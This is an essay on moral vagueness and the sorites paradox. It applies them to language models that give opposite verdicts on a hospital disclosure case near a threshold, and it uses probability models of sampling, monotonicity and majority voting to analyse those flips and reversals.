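# Moral vagueness and AI verdicts that flip near a threshold

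## Vague moral terms, thresholds and verdicts that flip

Moral vagueness is the vagueness of moral terms such as "permissible", "wrong" and "ought". Suppose a hospital can spare n people a serious illness only by disclosing another patient's confidential record without consent. Disclosure seems wrong if it spares one person and permissible if it spares a thousand. The answer changes somewhere in between, but no exact number seems to mark the change, and it would be odd to insist that 37 people are too few and 38 enough.

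Many people now put moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Asked about a case involving 40 people, a model may answer "permissible" on one run and "impermissible" on the next, even when the wording is identical. A flip is a pair of opposite verdicts on the same case, or on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. A flip near a moral threshold is less clearly an error than a flip on an arithmetic problem, because competent people also hesitate near the threshold and philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer.

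### The sorites argument

A borderline case is one where a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. The hospital's position with 40 people at risk is plausibly a borderline case of "permissible", because someone could know everything about the patient, the illness and the people and still not know whether the term applies. A moral threshold is the amount of a morally relevant factor, here the number of people spared, at which an act's moral status changes. A cut-off is an exact value for that threshold, such as 38 people, whether it is fixed by the facts, a judge or a rule.

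Now line up a thousand versions of the case, identical except that each spares one person more than the one before. This is a sorites series, a row of cases running by tiny steps from one where a term clearly applies to one where it clearly does not. Each step looks too small to matter. The claim that a tiny step never changes whether the term applies is known as tolerance, and it leads straight into a paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an entry last revised in August 2025, historians usually credit the first version to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains make a heap (in Greek, *soros*). For the hospital the argument runs:

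1. It is impermissible to disclose the record to spare 1 person.
2. If it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 1 person, it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 2.
3. If it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 2 people, it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 3.
4. And so on, up to: if it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 999 people, it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 1,000.
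5. Therefore it is impermissible to disclose it to spare 1,000 people.

The only rule of inference is modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"), applied 999 times. The argument works just as well from the other end:

1. It is permissible to disclose the record to spare 1,000 people.
2. If it is permissible to disclose it to spare 1,000 people, it is permissible to disclose it to spare 999.
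3. And so on, down to: if it is permissible to disclose it to spare 2 people, it is permissible to disclose it to spare 1.
4. Therefore it is permissible to disclose it to spare 1 person.

Each argument's conclusion contradicts the other's starting point, yet both arguments rest on the same steps. If "impermissible" simply means "not permissible", then "if it is impermissible for 1, it is impermissible for 2" is logically equivalent to "if it is permissible for 2, it is permissible for 1". So anyone who accepts the steps in one direction must accept them in the other. These three claims therefore cannot all be true: one person is not enough, a thousand people are enough, and one more person never makes the difference.

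Escaping the paradox requires giving up at least one of its assumptions. One could reject an end of the series and hold, with an absolutist about confidentiality, that no number of people would ever justify disclosure. One could refuse to apply logic to vague terms at all, as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, were inclined to do. Most philosophers instead reject the steps, or at least the claim that all of them are true. The logician George Boolos, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, gave a good reason to do so even apart from the paradox. He pointed out that the general claim of tolerance also implies the absurd conditional that if it is impermissible to disclose for 1 person, it is impermissible for 1,000.

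Rejecting tolerance, however, leads back to the claim that seemed incredible, that a single person can make the difference. If disclosure is impermissible to spare 1 person and permissible to spare 1,000, then in standard logic there is a smallest number, k, for which it is permissible. Disclosure to spare k − 1 people is wrong, but disclosure to spare k people is not. Epistemicists accept this cut-off and add that we cannot know where it lies. Indeterminists hold that there is no fact, or no fully settled fact, about whether disclosure is permissible in a borderline case.

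The puzzle can also be posed through questions instead of premises. In this version, called a forced march, someone must answer yes or no about each case in order. Asked about 1 person, then 2, then 3, a competent speaker must either keep saying "impermissible" all the way to a thousand or change her answer between two neighbouring cases that she regards as alike. The puzzle is relevant to language models partly because they are easy to question in this way.

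### Where vagueness enters a moral question

Moral philosophers have many examples with the same structure as the hospital case. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) argues that you may save your friend if only a few strangers will die as a result, but not if a great many will. He suggests that thirteen strangers is a borderline case. Here larger numbers count against the act, whereas in the hospital case they count for it. Dougherty gives three conditions for this structure: a morally relevant factor comes in degrees, the factor has a threshold that determines whether a moral property is present, and no precise degree seems to mark the threshold. The factor may also be the milliseconds of pleasure that would make up for a broken toe, or the cents you must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be at a restaurant by seven.

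In Dougherty's other paradigm, some moral properties consist of a cluster of features rather than a position on a scale, and a case can have some of the features and lack others. Suppose that a morally responsible person is rational, governs herself and can act on moral considerations. Someone with only two of these capacities may be a borderline case of a responsible person. The hospital case can involve a cluster too. If the patient did sign a consent form, understood it and was under no pressure, but had a high fever, it is vague whether she consented. This vagueness has nothing to do with n, the number of people at risk, so increasing n does not make it clearer whether she consented.

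The graded kind matters most for what follows because one can test it by varying a quantity. The published case most similar to the hospital case is Amputations, from *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield, 2016). It is impermissible to amputate one person's arm to save another person's life and permissible to do so to save a billion lives, but it is unclear how many lives must be at stake. *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* (Wen, 2024) begins with the case of killing one person to save others. Many people think this is wrong if it saves 5 and permissible if it saves a billion, and to at least some of them the case of saving 1,000 seems vague. Schoenfield also describes a father watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or for 31.

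The region of borderline cases has no clear edges either, a point made in *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (Gamester, 2025). In the father's case, 20 seconds may be clearly permissible or already borderline, and that question seems as hard to settle as the original one. Likewise, the hospital's borderline cases do not form a neat range from, say, 20 people to 200, with firm verdicts on either side.

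Schoenfield cites Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander, who use sorites reasoning against deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. A deontologist who admits that saving enough lives can justify imposing a mild discomfort on someone needs a threshold, and Ellis and Alexander object that any threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the vagueness of "permissible" consists in.

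### Doubts about moral vagueness

The best-known critic of the view that moral terms are vague is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Tormin reconstructs his argument in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*. Dworkin argues that someone who has weighed the reasons on both sides of a hard moral question and reached no conviction may say that she is uncertain. If she says that the question has no right answer, she makes a further moral claim, which she must support with moral arguments and not just her failure to decide. Uncertainty, rather than indeterminacy, is therefore the default in hard cases. On this view, a hospital ethicist who is stuck at 40 people should report that she does not know, and perhaps keep thinking. Tormin objects that Dworkin asks more of the person who sees no right answer than of the person who insists that there is one.

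The objection seems fair, but the defender of moral vagueness does not need it and can concede a good deal to Dworkin. His argument blocks the step from "nobody can tell" to "there is no fact". It does not rule out borderline cases in the neutral sense used here (and by Schoenfield), which leaves open whether a hidden right answer exists. To deny that there are borderline cases in this sense, one would have to suppose that more moral argument could in principle make the answer clear at every number. Such an argument is hard to imagine, because any reason for disclosing the record to spare 38 people is almost exactly as strong a reason for disclosing it to spare 37.

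A different doubt comes from moral theories that leave no room for vagueness. Schoenfield mentions two. One is a utilitarianism that always requires the act that brings about the most pleasure and assumes there is never any vagueness about which act that is. The other is a scalar theory, which only ranks acts as better or worse and doesn't use on/off words like "permissible". Both are coherent. But the utilitarian theory is exact only because of its assumption about pleasure, and that assumption needs justification, given how hard it is to weigh a patient's humiliation against forty bouts of illness. The scalar theory drops the hospital's question instead of answering it.

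Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that moral predicates show all the standard symptoms of vagueness. They come in degrees that nobody can measure exactly, lack visible boundaries, have borderline cases, seem to tolerate tiny changes, and give rise to sorites arguments. He anticipates a strict Kantian who says that honesty ends with the first lie, and replies that other examples are easy to find. It is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for tests. If so, it seems wrong to draw 4,999, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that it is wrong to draw a single millilitre. Similarly, if I ought to give £10 a month to charity, then it seems I ought to give £10.01, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that I ought to give away everything I have.

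Constantinescu calls these five symptoms interrelated, and a critic who rejects one will probably reject the others, so they do not amount to five separate proofs. In the thesis *Moral vagueness*, Zeller (2024) finds that the straightforward arguments for moral vagueness fail because of the problem of characterising what vagueness is. Zeller nonetheless concludes that the appearance of vagueness gives us reason to believe in it, and that the reasons for dismissing the appearance are unconvincing. That claim is modest but sufficient here. It also fits Williams's remark in *Indeterminate Oughts* that anyone who denies all moral vagueness has to explain away every apparent moral sorites series, and there are a great many.

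### What vagueness is not

Several other things can make a moral question hard to answer or make two people answer it differently, and they are easy to mistake for vagueness.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which she meant. She cannot remove vagueness this way. Even after she has settled on "young person", some people are neither clearly young nor clearly not, and she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The hospital's question is also ambiguous, because "may" can concern the law or morality. Someone who answers "no, it is illegal" and then "yes, it would be right" has not flipped, because she has answered two different questions.

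Missing information is the most common reason for not knowing what to do. Williams uses a pair of cases to distinguish it from vagueness. In both, you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. In the first, you do not remember what you said, and a recording would settle the matter. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were unclear and you were neither plainly sober nor plainly too drunk to make a binding promise. A recording would not help, because you already have all the facts and they do not settle whether you promised. Similarly, the hospital lacks information if it does not know how contagious the illness is. But if it knows that exactly 40 people will fall ill and still cannot say whether disclosure is permissible, the difficulty is something other than missing information, such as vagueness.

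The difficulty may lie in moral uncertainty, which Wen distinguishes from moral vagueness. A hospital ethicist can be unsure whether a consequentialist or a deontological theory is correct, or how much weight privacy deserves. Such doubts often accompany vagueness and are hard to separate from it in practice, but being unsure about a matter is not the same as finding it vague. Gamester, for example, does not know how much cash is in his wallet but is confident that the amount is not vague. Being certain of the correct theory would not necessarily help either, because a convinced deontologist who allows exceptions for large enough numbers still has to say how large the numbers must be.

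Context-dependence also differs from vagueness. A man of 1.8 metres may be tall for one population and not for another, and two speakers who have different populations in mind can both be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness stresses that fixing the context does not remove borderline cases, since some people within any one population are borderline tall. What a hospital may disclose might likewise differ between an epidemic and an ordinary week, but even within the epidemic no number clearly separates permissible from impermissible disclosure.

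Incommensurable values are values with no common measure. Some philosophers say that Michelangelo was neither more creative than Mozart, nor less, nor exactly as creative. Dougherty argues in *Vague Value* that incommensurability differs from vagueness. An embryo's development seems to contain no precise point at which destroying it becomes wrong, but this vagueness doesn't involve two values that resist comparison. Incommensurability also brings its own vagueness. In a row of ever less creative Michelangelos, the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, but there is no sharp line where the comparison becomes possible. Williams, following the philosopher John Broome, instead treats incommensurability as a kind of vagueness, holding that when two goods resist comparison, it is indeterminate how much of one is worth how much of the other. In a later survey, *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in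 Ethics*, Dougherty calls an account of this sort attractive but notes that Ruth Chang rejects it. If Broome is right, the hospital case may be vague because it is indeterminate how much one person's privacy is worth relative to other people's health.

### Why a model's answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

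Suppose the model must reply with a single word, and only "permissible" and "impermissible" have any real chance. Let d be the score of "permissible" minus the score of "impermissible". The probability of "permissible" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the higher score. As an invented but reasonable example, suppose d is 0.4 when 40 people are at risk and 6 when a thousand are. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "permissible" about 60% of the time in the 40-person case, and two independent runs disagree 48% of the time. In the thousand-person case, two runs disagree about once in two hundred. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "permissible" in the 40-person case from about 60% to 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the higher-scoring word approaches 100%,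 and in principle the flips stop.

The model's response curve plots the probability of "permissible" against n. In this simple picture, the curve climbs from near zero to near one, and flips on a repeated question are frequent only where the probability is near one half.

In practice, many models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and one random choice early on can lead to a paragraph about trust in doctors in one run and about contagion in another. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the text strongly favors one side, so both answers sound confident even though they are inconsistent. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers either, since tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations can change the verdict when two options are nearly tied.

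Rewording a question can also flip the verdict, because it changes the probabilities of the model's answers and not just which answer is drawn. "Is it permissible to disclose the record?" and "Would it be wrong to disclose the record?" ask for the same judgement, but the model may lean towards disclosure under one phrasing and against it under the other. The order in which the question lists the two options, or an unrelated remark earlier in the conversation, may also shift the probabilities. These flips can still happen at a temperature of zero.

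Sampling and wording can flip a model's answer even when the question contains no vague terms. If the model's scores for two answers to a multiplication problem are close, its answer can flip there too, and nobody would excuse that. These causes explain how a flip happens, but not whether anything is wrong with it. In the hospital case, the vagueness of "permissible" might excuse the flip. If 40 people really is a borderline number, neither verdict is a clear mistake, and a thoughtful doctor might give one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday. But the two verdicts contradict each other, nothing in the case has changed between them, and the hospital can only do one thing with the record.

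## What monotonicity requires and which flips break it

Suppose a language model's verdicts are that the hospital may disclose the patient's record to spare 18 people but may not disclose it to spare 22. These verdicts look worse together than two opposite verdicts about sparing the same 40 people. Competent people can disagree about whether 18 is enough or whether 22 is, but hardly anyone thinks that 18 is enough and 22 is too few.

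Monotonicity requires that strengthening the case for an act, all else equal, never turns "permissible" into "impermissible". The pair breaks this requirement because it permits the act in the weaker case and forbids it in the stronger one. Such a pair is called a reversal. In the hospital case, monotonicity means that if disclosure to spare m people is permissible, so is disclosure to spare any larger number n. Equivalently, if disclosure to spare n people is impermissible, so is disclosure to spare any smaller number.

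Monotone verdicts on the thousand hospital cases therefore form an unbroken run of "impermissible" followed by an unbroken run of "permissible", and either run may be empty. There are 2^1000 ways to assign the two verdicts to the cases, but only 1,001 are monotone, one for each possible cut-off and one that never permits disclosure. Monotonicity doesn't determine which of the 1,001 is correct. An absolutist about confidentiality satisfies it, and so does someone who would disclose the record to spare two people. Monotonicity allows at most one change of verdict, from "impermissible" to "permissible", whereas tolerance rules out any change between neighbouring cases.

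### When a larger number does not strengthen the case

The requirement applies only if adding people never weakens the case for disclosure. Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, builds this condition into the sorites series. He calls a series for a term F monotonic if no step gives the next case a stronger claim to be F than the case before it. The hospital series starts with a clear case of "impermissible", so it meets this condition only if adding a person never strengthens the claim that disclosure is impermissible. Wright's condition concerns the cases, whereas monotonicity as defined above concerns the verdicts on them. If the cases fail the condition, both verdicts in an apparent reversal may be correct.

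Test writers can easily break the condition by accident. Showing the record to ten doctors may be enough to protect 20 people, while protecting 20,000 may require publishing it, which harms the patient more. With 20,000 people at risk, the hospital may also have alternatives, such as a public warning that names nobody, which would make disclosing the record harder to justify. Even if a test question changes only the number, readers may reasonably assume that these other things have changed too.

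Very large numbers cause a different problem, because they make the story hard to believe. Suppose the claim is that disclosing one patient's record would spare eight billion people, roughly everyone alive. A sensible reader will suspect that the claim is false, or that somebody is using a huge number to manipulate her. If she gives a claim about n people a probability c, the expected number spared is c × n, which shrinks if c falls by a larger factor than n rises. For example, if she gives a claim about 1,000 people a probability of one half, the expected number is 500. If she gives the claim about eight billion a probability of one in a hundred million, the expected number is 80. She can then permit disclosure for the thousand and forbid it for the eight billion without inconsistency.

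This excuse has limits. If the question stipulates that the figure is certain, a reader who doubts it anyway is answering a different question, so her answer is not evidence about monotonicity. Tests for reversals should therefore use numbers that a hospital could plausibly face.

Monotonicity also doesn't apply when it is unsettled which of two cases is stronger, as can happen with incommensurable values. Suppose the record in the 18-person case contains only a vaccination date, and the record in the 22-person case contains a psychiatric history. Disclosure in the second case offers more benefit but is a greater intrusion on privacy, so someone who permits only the first disclosure has not violated monotonicity.

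### Why the order can be clear when the line is not

Linguists use a principle much like monotonicity to explain words such as "taller". Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, imagines that Sean is five foot eight, Jude is five foot seven, and both are borderline cases of "tall". Some ways of making "tall" exact count both men as tall, some count neither, and some count only Sean, but no acceptable way counts only Jude. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, calls the general principle a consistency constraint. If one way of drawing the line puts x on the "tall" side and y on the other, no way of drawing it does the reverse.

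Some theories of the comparative need this constraint because they define "taller" in terms of "tall". On one such definition, Sean is taller than Jude if there is at least one way of drawing the line on which Sean is tall and Jude is not. If there were another way on which only Jude was tall, Jude would also be taller than Sean, and "taller" would no longer rank people. The constraint helps explain how a comparative can be precise when the plain adjective is vague. Kennedy points out that when two people's heights barely differ, we are unwilling to call one tall and the other not, but quite willing to call one taller.

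Klein's theory also shows how a verdict can change without any mistake. A speaker who is shown two blocks calls the larger one tall, then calls that same block short when someone adds several taller blocks. Klein denies that the first judgement was an error, because the comparison class (the set of things under consideration) has changed. But the order of the original two blocks stays fixed, because no comparison class that contains both makes the smaller one tall and the larger one not.

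Klein's theory covers adjectives that accept modifiers such as "very" and "fairly". "Permissible" fits less easily, since "very permissible" sounds odd. But the reasons for disclosure come in degrees, and on a natural view disclosure is permissible when they are strong enough to justify the breach of confidence. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, state the general principle for adjectives that if x is F, and y is at least as F as x, then y is F. They think their principles extend naturally to phrases such as "more reason". In the hospital case, if there is enough reason to disclose the record for 18 people, and at least as much reason for 22 with the same breach of confidence, then there is enough reason for 22.

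Dorr and colleagues add that context-sensitive words must keep the same meaning throughout. A $6 coffee may be expensive and a $7 sandwich not, because coffees and sandwiches are judged by different standards. Two verdicts that appear to reverse might likewise be consistent if the standard for "permissible" changed between them. Such a change is hard to believe within one conversation about one hospital. It is easier to believe across two separate conversations, but if the wording and the hospital are the same, it is unclear what would have changed the standard.

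### Four kinds of instability

When a language model answers "permissible" about a case with 20 people and then "impermissible" when asked again, it breaks the simple requirement to judge the same case the same way. It does not break monotonicity as defined here, because neither case is stronger than the other. A judge who always permits disclosure for 18 people but always forbids it for 22 breaks monotonicity, even though she never flips on a repeated case.

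The language model's cut-off can also move between conversations. Suppose it permits disclosure at 17 or more people in one conversation, but only at 23 or more in another. Its verdict then flips for every number from 17 to 22, even though each conversation is monotone.

A reversal within one conversation does break monotonicity. No cut-off makes both "permissible for 18" and "impermissible for 22" correct, and any cut-off from 19 to 22 makes both wrong. The verdicts conflict even though both cases are borderline, because they have what philosophers call a penumbral connection, a logical tie between borderline statements that holds however one makes "permissible" precise.

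A reversal between separate conversations is harder to classify. An AI might permit disclosure for 18 people in one conversation and forbid it for 22 in another. Whenever the cut-off differs by two or more people between conversations, at least one such pair of verdicts is possible, and cut-offs of 17 and 23 allow 15 of them. Together the answers break monotonicity, even though the answers within each conversation respect it. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the answers have to fit together, as they do when one hospital relies on both.

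Wright holds that a competent speaker may give either verdict on any single borderline case, provided she qualifies it suitably. If one person struggles to say whether a shade between yellow and orange is yellow, and another finds it just about yellow, neither is at fault. In the hospital case, this would allow either verdict on 18 people and either verdict on 22. But it would not follow that someone may permit disclosure for 18 people and forbid it for 22 in the same conversation.

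### Independent noise and a single cut-off

Repeating one question many times reveals how often a language model flips, but not whether it also reverses. Suppose that its response curve is

p(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 20)/4)),

where p(n) is the probability of "permissible" when n people are at risk. This invented curve is evenly split at 20 people and rises gradually on both sides. It gives p(18) = 0.378 and p(22) = 0.622 near the middle, and p(5) = 0.023 and p(35) = 0.977 further out.

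At least two models produce exactly this curve. In the independent-noise model, the language model answers each question "permissible" with probability p(n), independently of its earlier answers. In the single-cut-off model, it draws a random cut-off at the start of each conversation, keeps it, and answers "permissible" whenever n is at or above it. The two response curves are identical if the probability of drawing a cut-off at or below n is p(n).

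In one of Wright's examples, an observer looks at a line of 100 soldiers, from 6'6" down to 5'6", and judges by eye whether each is at least 5'10". There is an exact cut-off, but near it she will hesitate and sometimes contradict herself. If she misjudges each soldier's height separately, her errors follow the independent-noise model, and she may accept a soldier who is shorter than one she rejects. If she sees the heights correctly but imagines 5'10" as an inch higher than it is, she sets the cut-off too high but never makes such a reversal.

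Suppose a user asks about both 18 and 22 people in one conversation. Under independent noise, the probability of "permissible" for 18 and "impermissible" for 22 is 0.378 × (1 − 0.622), or about 14%. A single cut-off can never produce this pair, because it would have to be both at most 18 and above 22. For 5 and 35 people, independent noise gives this reversal a probability of 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.05%, roughly one conversation in 1,900. Frequent reversals between numbers this far apart would therefore count against both models.

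| What the user asks | Bad result | Independent noise | Single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people, twice, in separate conversations | Flip | 47% | 47% |
| 18 people, twice, in one conversation | Flip | 47% | 0% |
| 18 and 22 people, in separate conversations | Reversal | 14% | 14% |
| 18 and 22 people, in one conversation | Reversal | 14% | 0% |
| 5 and 35 people, in separate conversations | Reversal | 0.05% | 0.05% |
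| 5 and 35 people, in one conversation | Reversal | 0.05% | 0% |

A user cannot tell the two models apart by asking one question per conversation, because a new cut-off for each conversation has the same effect as fresh noise. The test needs at least two questions in the same conversation, and asking about more numbers makes it much more reliable. If a user asks about every number from 1 to 40, a single cut-off never produces a reversal, while independent noise produces at least one in more than 99% of conversations.

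Under independent noise, a reversal between two numbers is much like a flip on a single number. A user who asks about 20 people twice gets "permissible" and then "impermissible" 25% of the time. If she asks about 20 people and then 21, she gets that sequence 22% of the time.

If both questions are put in one conversation, the language model may simply repeat its first answer, which is part of the text from which it computes the second. A language model that always repeated its first verdict would never reverse, but it would have no cut-off either. How often the verdict changes in the right direction shows whether this is happening. With a single cut-off, 24% of conversations go from "impermissible" for 18 people to "permissible" for 22, and 95% go from "impermissible" for 5 to "permissible" for 35, while a language model that only repeats itself never makes either change.

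Real behaviour may lie between the two models, since someone can have a rough cut-off in mind and apply it unsteadily. In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) examine a theory of this kind for ordinary categories: people decide whether an item belongs to a category by placing a threshold on a scale of similarity. They analyse the data with the Rasch model, in which the probability of a "yes" rises gradually as an item moves past a person's threshold.

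Judging from the response curve alone, the reversal rate for 18 and 22 people could be anywhere from 0% to 38%. It would be 38% if the language model forbade disclosure for 22 people in exactly those conversations in which it permitted disclosure for 18. Reversal rates can be high in other kinds of judgement. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five language models reversed the expected order in about 28% to 33% of its English dose-response items, which concern probabilities.

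Human choices can also follow gradual curves like this one. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) considers decisions such as whether a physician should prescribe a treatment or a judge should grant probation. With full information, the decision maker would typically follow a cut-off rule, but in practice the probability of each choice can change gradually around the threshold. Zhang shows that, under fairly mild conditions, an S-shaped curve is the best response when it takes effort to tell neighbouring cases apart. This explanation fits the soldiers case better than the hospital case, where the question states the number and telling 18 from 22 takes little effort. The noise in the hospital case more likely comes from weighing the people at risk against the patient's privacy, and that weighing could vary from question to question or stay the same throughout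 a conversation.

Economists disagree about a similar choice between models. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a person who can take $5 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The standard model adds independent noise to the value of each option. The alternative adds noise only to the person's risk aversion and assumes that she then chooses without error. A more risk-averse person should be less likely to gamble, and in the alternative model she always is. In the standard model, her probability of gambling starts to rise once her risk aversion passes about 0.75 on one common scale, because the calculated values of the two options become so close that the noise largely determines her choice. The choice of model also affects estimates from real data. For 253 experimental subjects, estimated risk aversion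 was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the alternative.

The parallel is loose, because Apesteguia and Ballester study how a probability changes as a person's tastes change, whereas a reversal is a pair of verdicts. Under independent noise, reversals occur even though the hospital's response curve rises everywhere. But in both settings, placing the noise in one shared quantity guarantees monotonicity, while adding it separately to each evaluation does not. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the criticism of the standard models but think some of that criticism requires monotonicity in decisions where it isn't clear that monotonicity should hold. A similar caution applies to hospital questions that fail Wright's condition.

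### Averages and majority votes

A rising response curve does not prove that every run is monotone, although monotone runs always average to a monotone curve. If we write 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "impermissible", the value in a monotone run never falls as n increases. The response curve is the average of these values over all runs, so if no run falls between 18 and 22, the curve cannot fall there either.

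The curve can rise even when some conversations contain a reversal. Suppose a language model considers disclosure for both 18 and 22 people in each of ten conversations. It permits disclosure only for 18 people in three conversations, only for 22 in five, for both in one and for neither in one. The permission rate rises from 40% for 18 people to 60% for 22, but the three conversations where the model permits disclosure only for 18 are reversals.

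A falling curve, however, does show reversals. If the probability of "permissible" is 60% for 18 people and 50% for 22, disclosure must be judged permissible for 18 and impermissible for 22 in at least 10% of runs. This assumes that the drop is too large to be chance and that asking both questions in one conversation does not change the probabilities.

An obvious remedy for flipping is to ask the same question in several separate conversations and accept the majority verdict. For three votes, the probability of a "permissible" majority is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability on a single run. With the response curve above and fresh conversations for each number, voting has the following effect:

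| Votes per number | "Permissible" for 18 | "Permissible" for 22 | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% | 10% |
| 9 | 22% | 78% | 5% |
| 101 | 0.6% | 99.4% | under 0.01% |

As the number of votes grows, the curve approaches a vertical step at 20 people. Voting does not help at exactly 20, because each run is equally likely to go either way, and so is the majority. If the language model replies with a single word, setting the temperature to zero produces the same step, because both methods select the more probable word. If it writes out reasoning first, the two methods can give different verdicts, because its reasoning at temperature zero may not lead to the most common one.

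If each conversation has a single cut-off, taking a majority vote across the same conversations at every number eliminates reversals completely. The majority permits disclosure at a number n exactly when more than half of the cut-offs are at or below n, so its verdict changes only once, at the median cut-off. Under independent noise, reusing the same conversations doesn't help, and nine votes still leave a reversal rate of about 5%.

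Voting can also make reversals more common, because it strengthens whatever tendency the language model already has. Suppose the model answers "permissible" with a probability of 60% for 18 people and 40% for 22. If the noise is independent, single answers reverse 36% of the time, majorities of nine 54%, and majorities of 101 about 96%.

Even when voting removes the reversals, it provides no evidence that 20 is the right number. The majority's cut-off is at 20 because the language model is equally likely to give either answer there. If a different wording moves the response curve by five people, the cut-off moves by five people too. Someone who sees only the majority verdict also can't tell how close the vote was. With 101 votes, the majority answer for 22 people is almost always "permissible", although 38% of individual runs give the opposite answer.

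## If there is a sharp line that nobody can know

In the earlier example, majority voting put the language model's cut-off at 20 people, but the votes gave no evidence that 20 is correct. According to epistemicism, some number is correct, although nobody can find out which. The best-known defence of this view is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's 1994 book *Vagueness*.

### From ordinary logic to a hidden cut-off

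The proof that there is a line comes from the sorites argument. If 1 person is too few to make the act permissible and 1,000 are enough, standard logic implies that there is a last impermissible case.

Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemicist treatment of moral terms against several recent objections. He gives a proof of this kind for Schoenfield's father in the park, then adds the premise that no human is in a position to know where the change comes. It follows that there is a moral truth we are not in a position to know. The proof doesn't use words such as "sharp" or "determinately", so nobody can reject it by disputing what those words mean. It also doesn't assume epistemicism, and some indeterminists accept every step.

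Epistemicists add two things to this proof. The first is bivalence, the principle that the sentence "Disclosure to spare 40 people is permissible" is either true or false. Williamson argues that denying bivalence leads to a contradiction. Suppose that neither the sentence nor its negation is true. The sentence is true exactly when disclosure is permissible, so disclosure is not permissible. But the negation is true exactly when disclosure is not permissible, so it is not the case that disclosure is not permissible. Wright (1994) replies in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that indeterminists should not describe borderline cases as "neither true nor false". On his view the matter is open, which is consistent with either verdict, whereas describing a case as "neither" implies that both verdicts are mistaken.

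The other addition explains why we can't find the line. How people use "permissible" in countless arguments and everyday remarks, together with facts about their surroundings, determines which acts the word applies to. Williamson denies that anyone could calculate the cut-off from this use. In particular, it need not lie where half of all speakers would say "permissible". But if people had used the word slightly differently, its meaning would have been slightly different and the cut-off would have moved a little. Philosophers call this sensitivity semantic plasticity.

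Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure is permissible for 38 or more people, and that small changes in how people use the word "permissible" could have put the cut-off anywhere from 28 to 48. An ethicist who believes that disclosure is permissible for 40 people is right. But if the cut-off had been 45, she would have accepted the same sentence and been wrong. Her belief is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false, and Williamson holds that an unsafe belief is not knowledge even when it is true. She can know that disclosure is permissible for 48 or more people and impermissible for 27 or fewer, because none of these small changes would have made those beliefs false. The 20 cases from 28 to 47 are borderline.

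Knowledge needs a buffer, which Williamson calls a margin for error. Wright illustrates it with a row of colour patches that changes gradually from red to orange. To know by looking that a patch is red, you must be reliable about patches like it, which requires the patches on either side to be red too. So you can't know that one patch is red and the next is orange, even if the line falls between them.

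Williamson allows that creatures with much greater cognitive powers than ours could know where the line is, and Hawthorne adds that we could in principle learn it from them.

### What each explanation costs

Whether this account suits "permissible" depends partly on what moral properties are. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty contrasts two kinds of moral realist. Stance-dependent realists think moral facts hold because of our actual or idealised attitudes or conventions. For them, "permissible" resembles "bald", and they face the familiar objection that messy human practices could hardly produce such an exact line.

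Robust realists think that moral properties are part of the deep structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks about them. They can borrow a theory of how words for natural kinds work. People use "orangutan" imprecisely, but the word refers to a real biological kind because their use comes close to it. Philosophers call such a kind a reference magnet. It may have an exact boundary that no biologist could discover. Similarly, if the world contains a property of permissibility with an exact boundary, our use of "permissible" only has to come close to that property for the word to refer to it.

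Hawthorne points out that this is not a version of Williamson's explanation. If the magnet is strong enough, small changes in how we use the word "permissible" would not move the cut-off, so by Williamson's standard the word would not be vague. Our ignorance of the hospital's number would be ordinary ignorance, like not knowing a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. Semantic plasticity returns if there are many nearly identical moral properties and none attracts the word more strongly than the others.

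Dougherty thinks every epistemic explanation of moral vagueness has two surprising consequences. The first is that there are moral facts nobody can know, such as exactly how many cents you must be willing to spend on a taxi to keep a promise. The second is that if a tiny difference can separate permissible acts from wrong ones, the distinction may matter less than we usually think.

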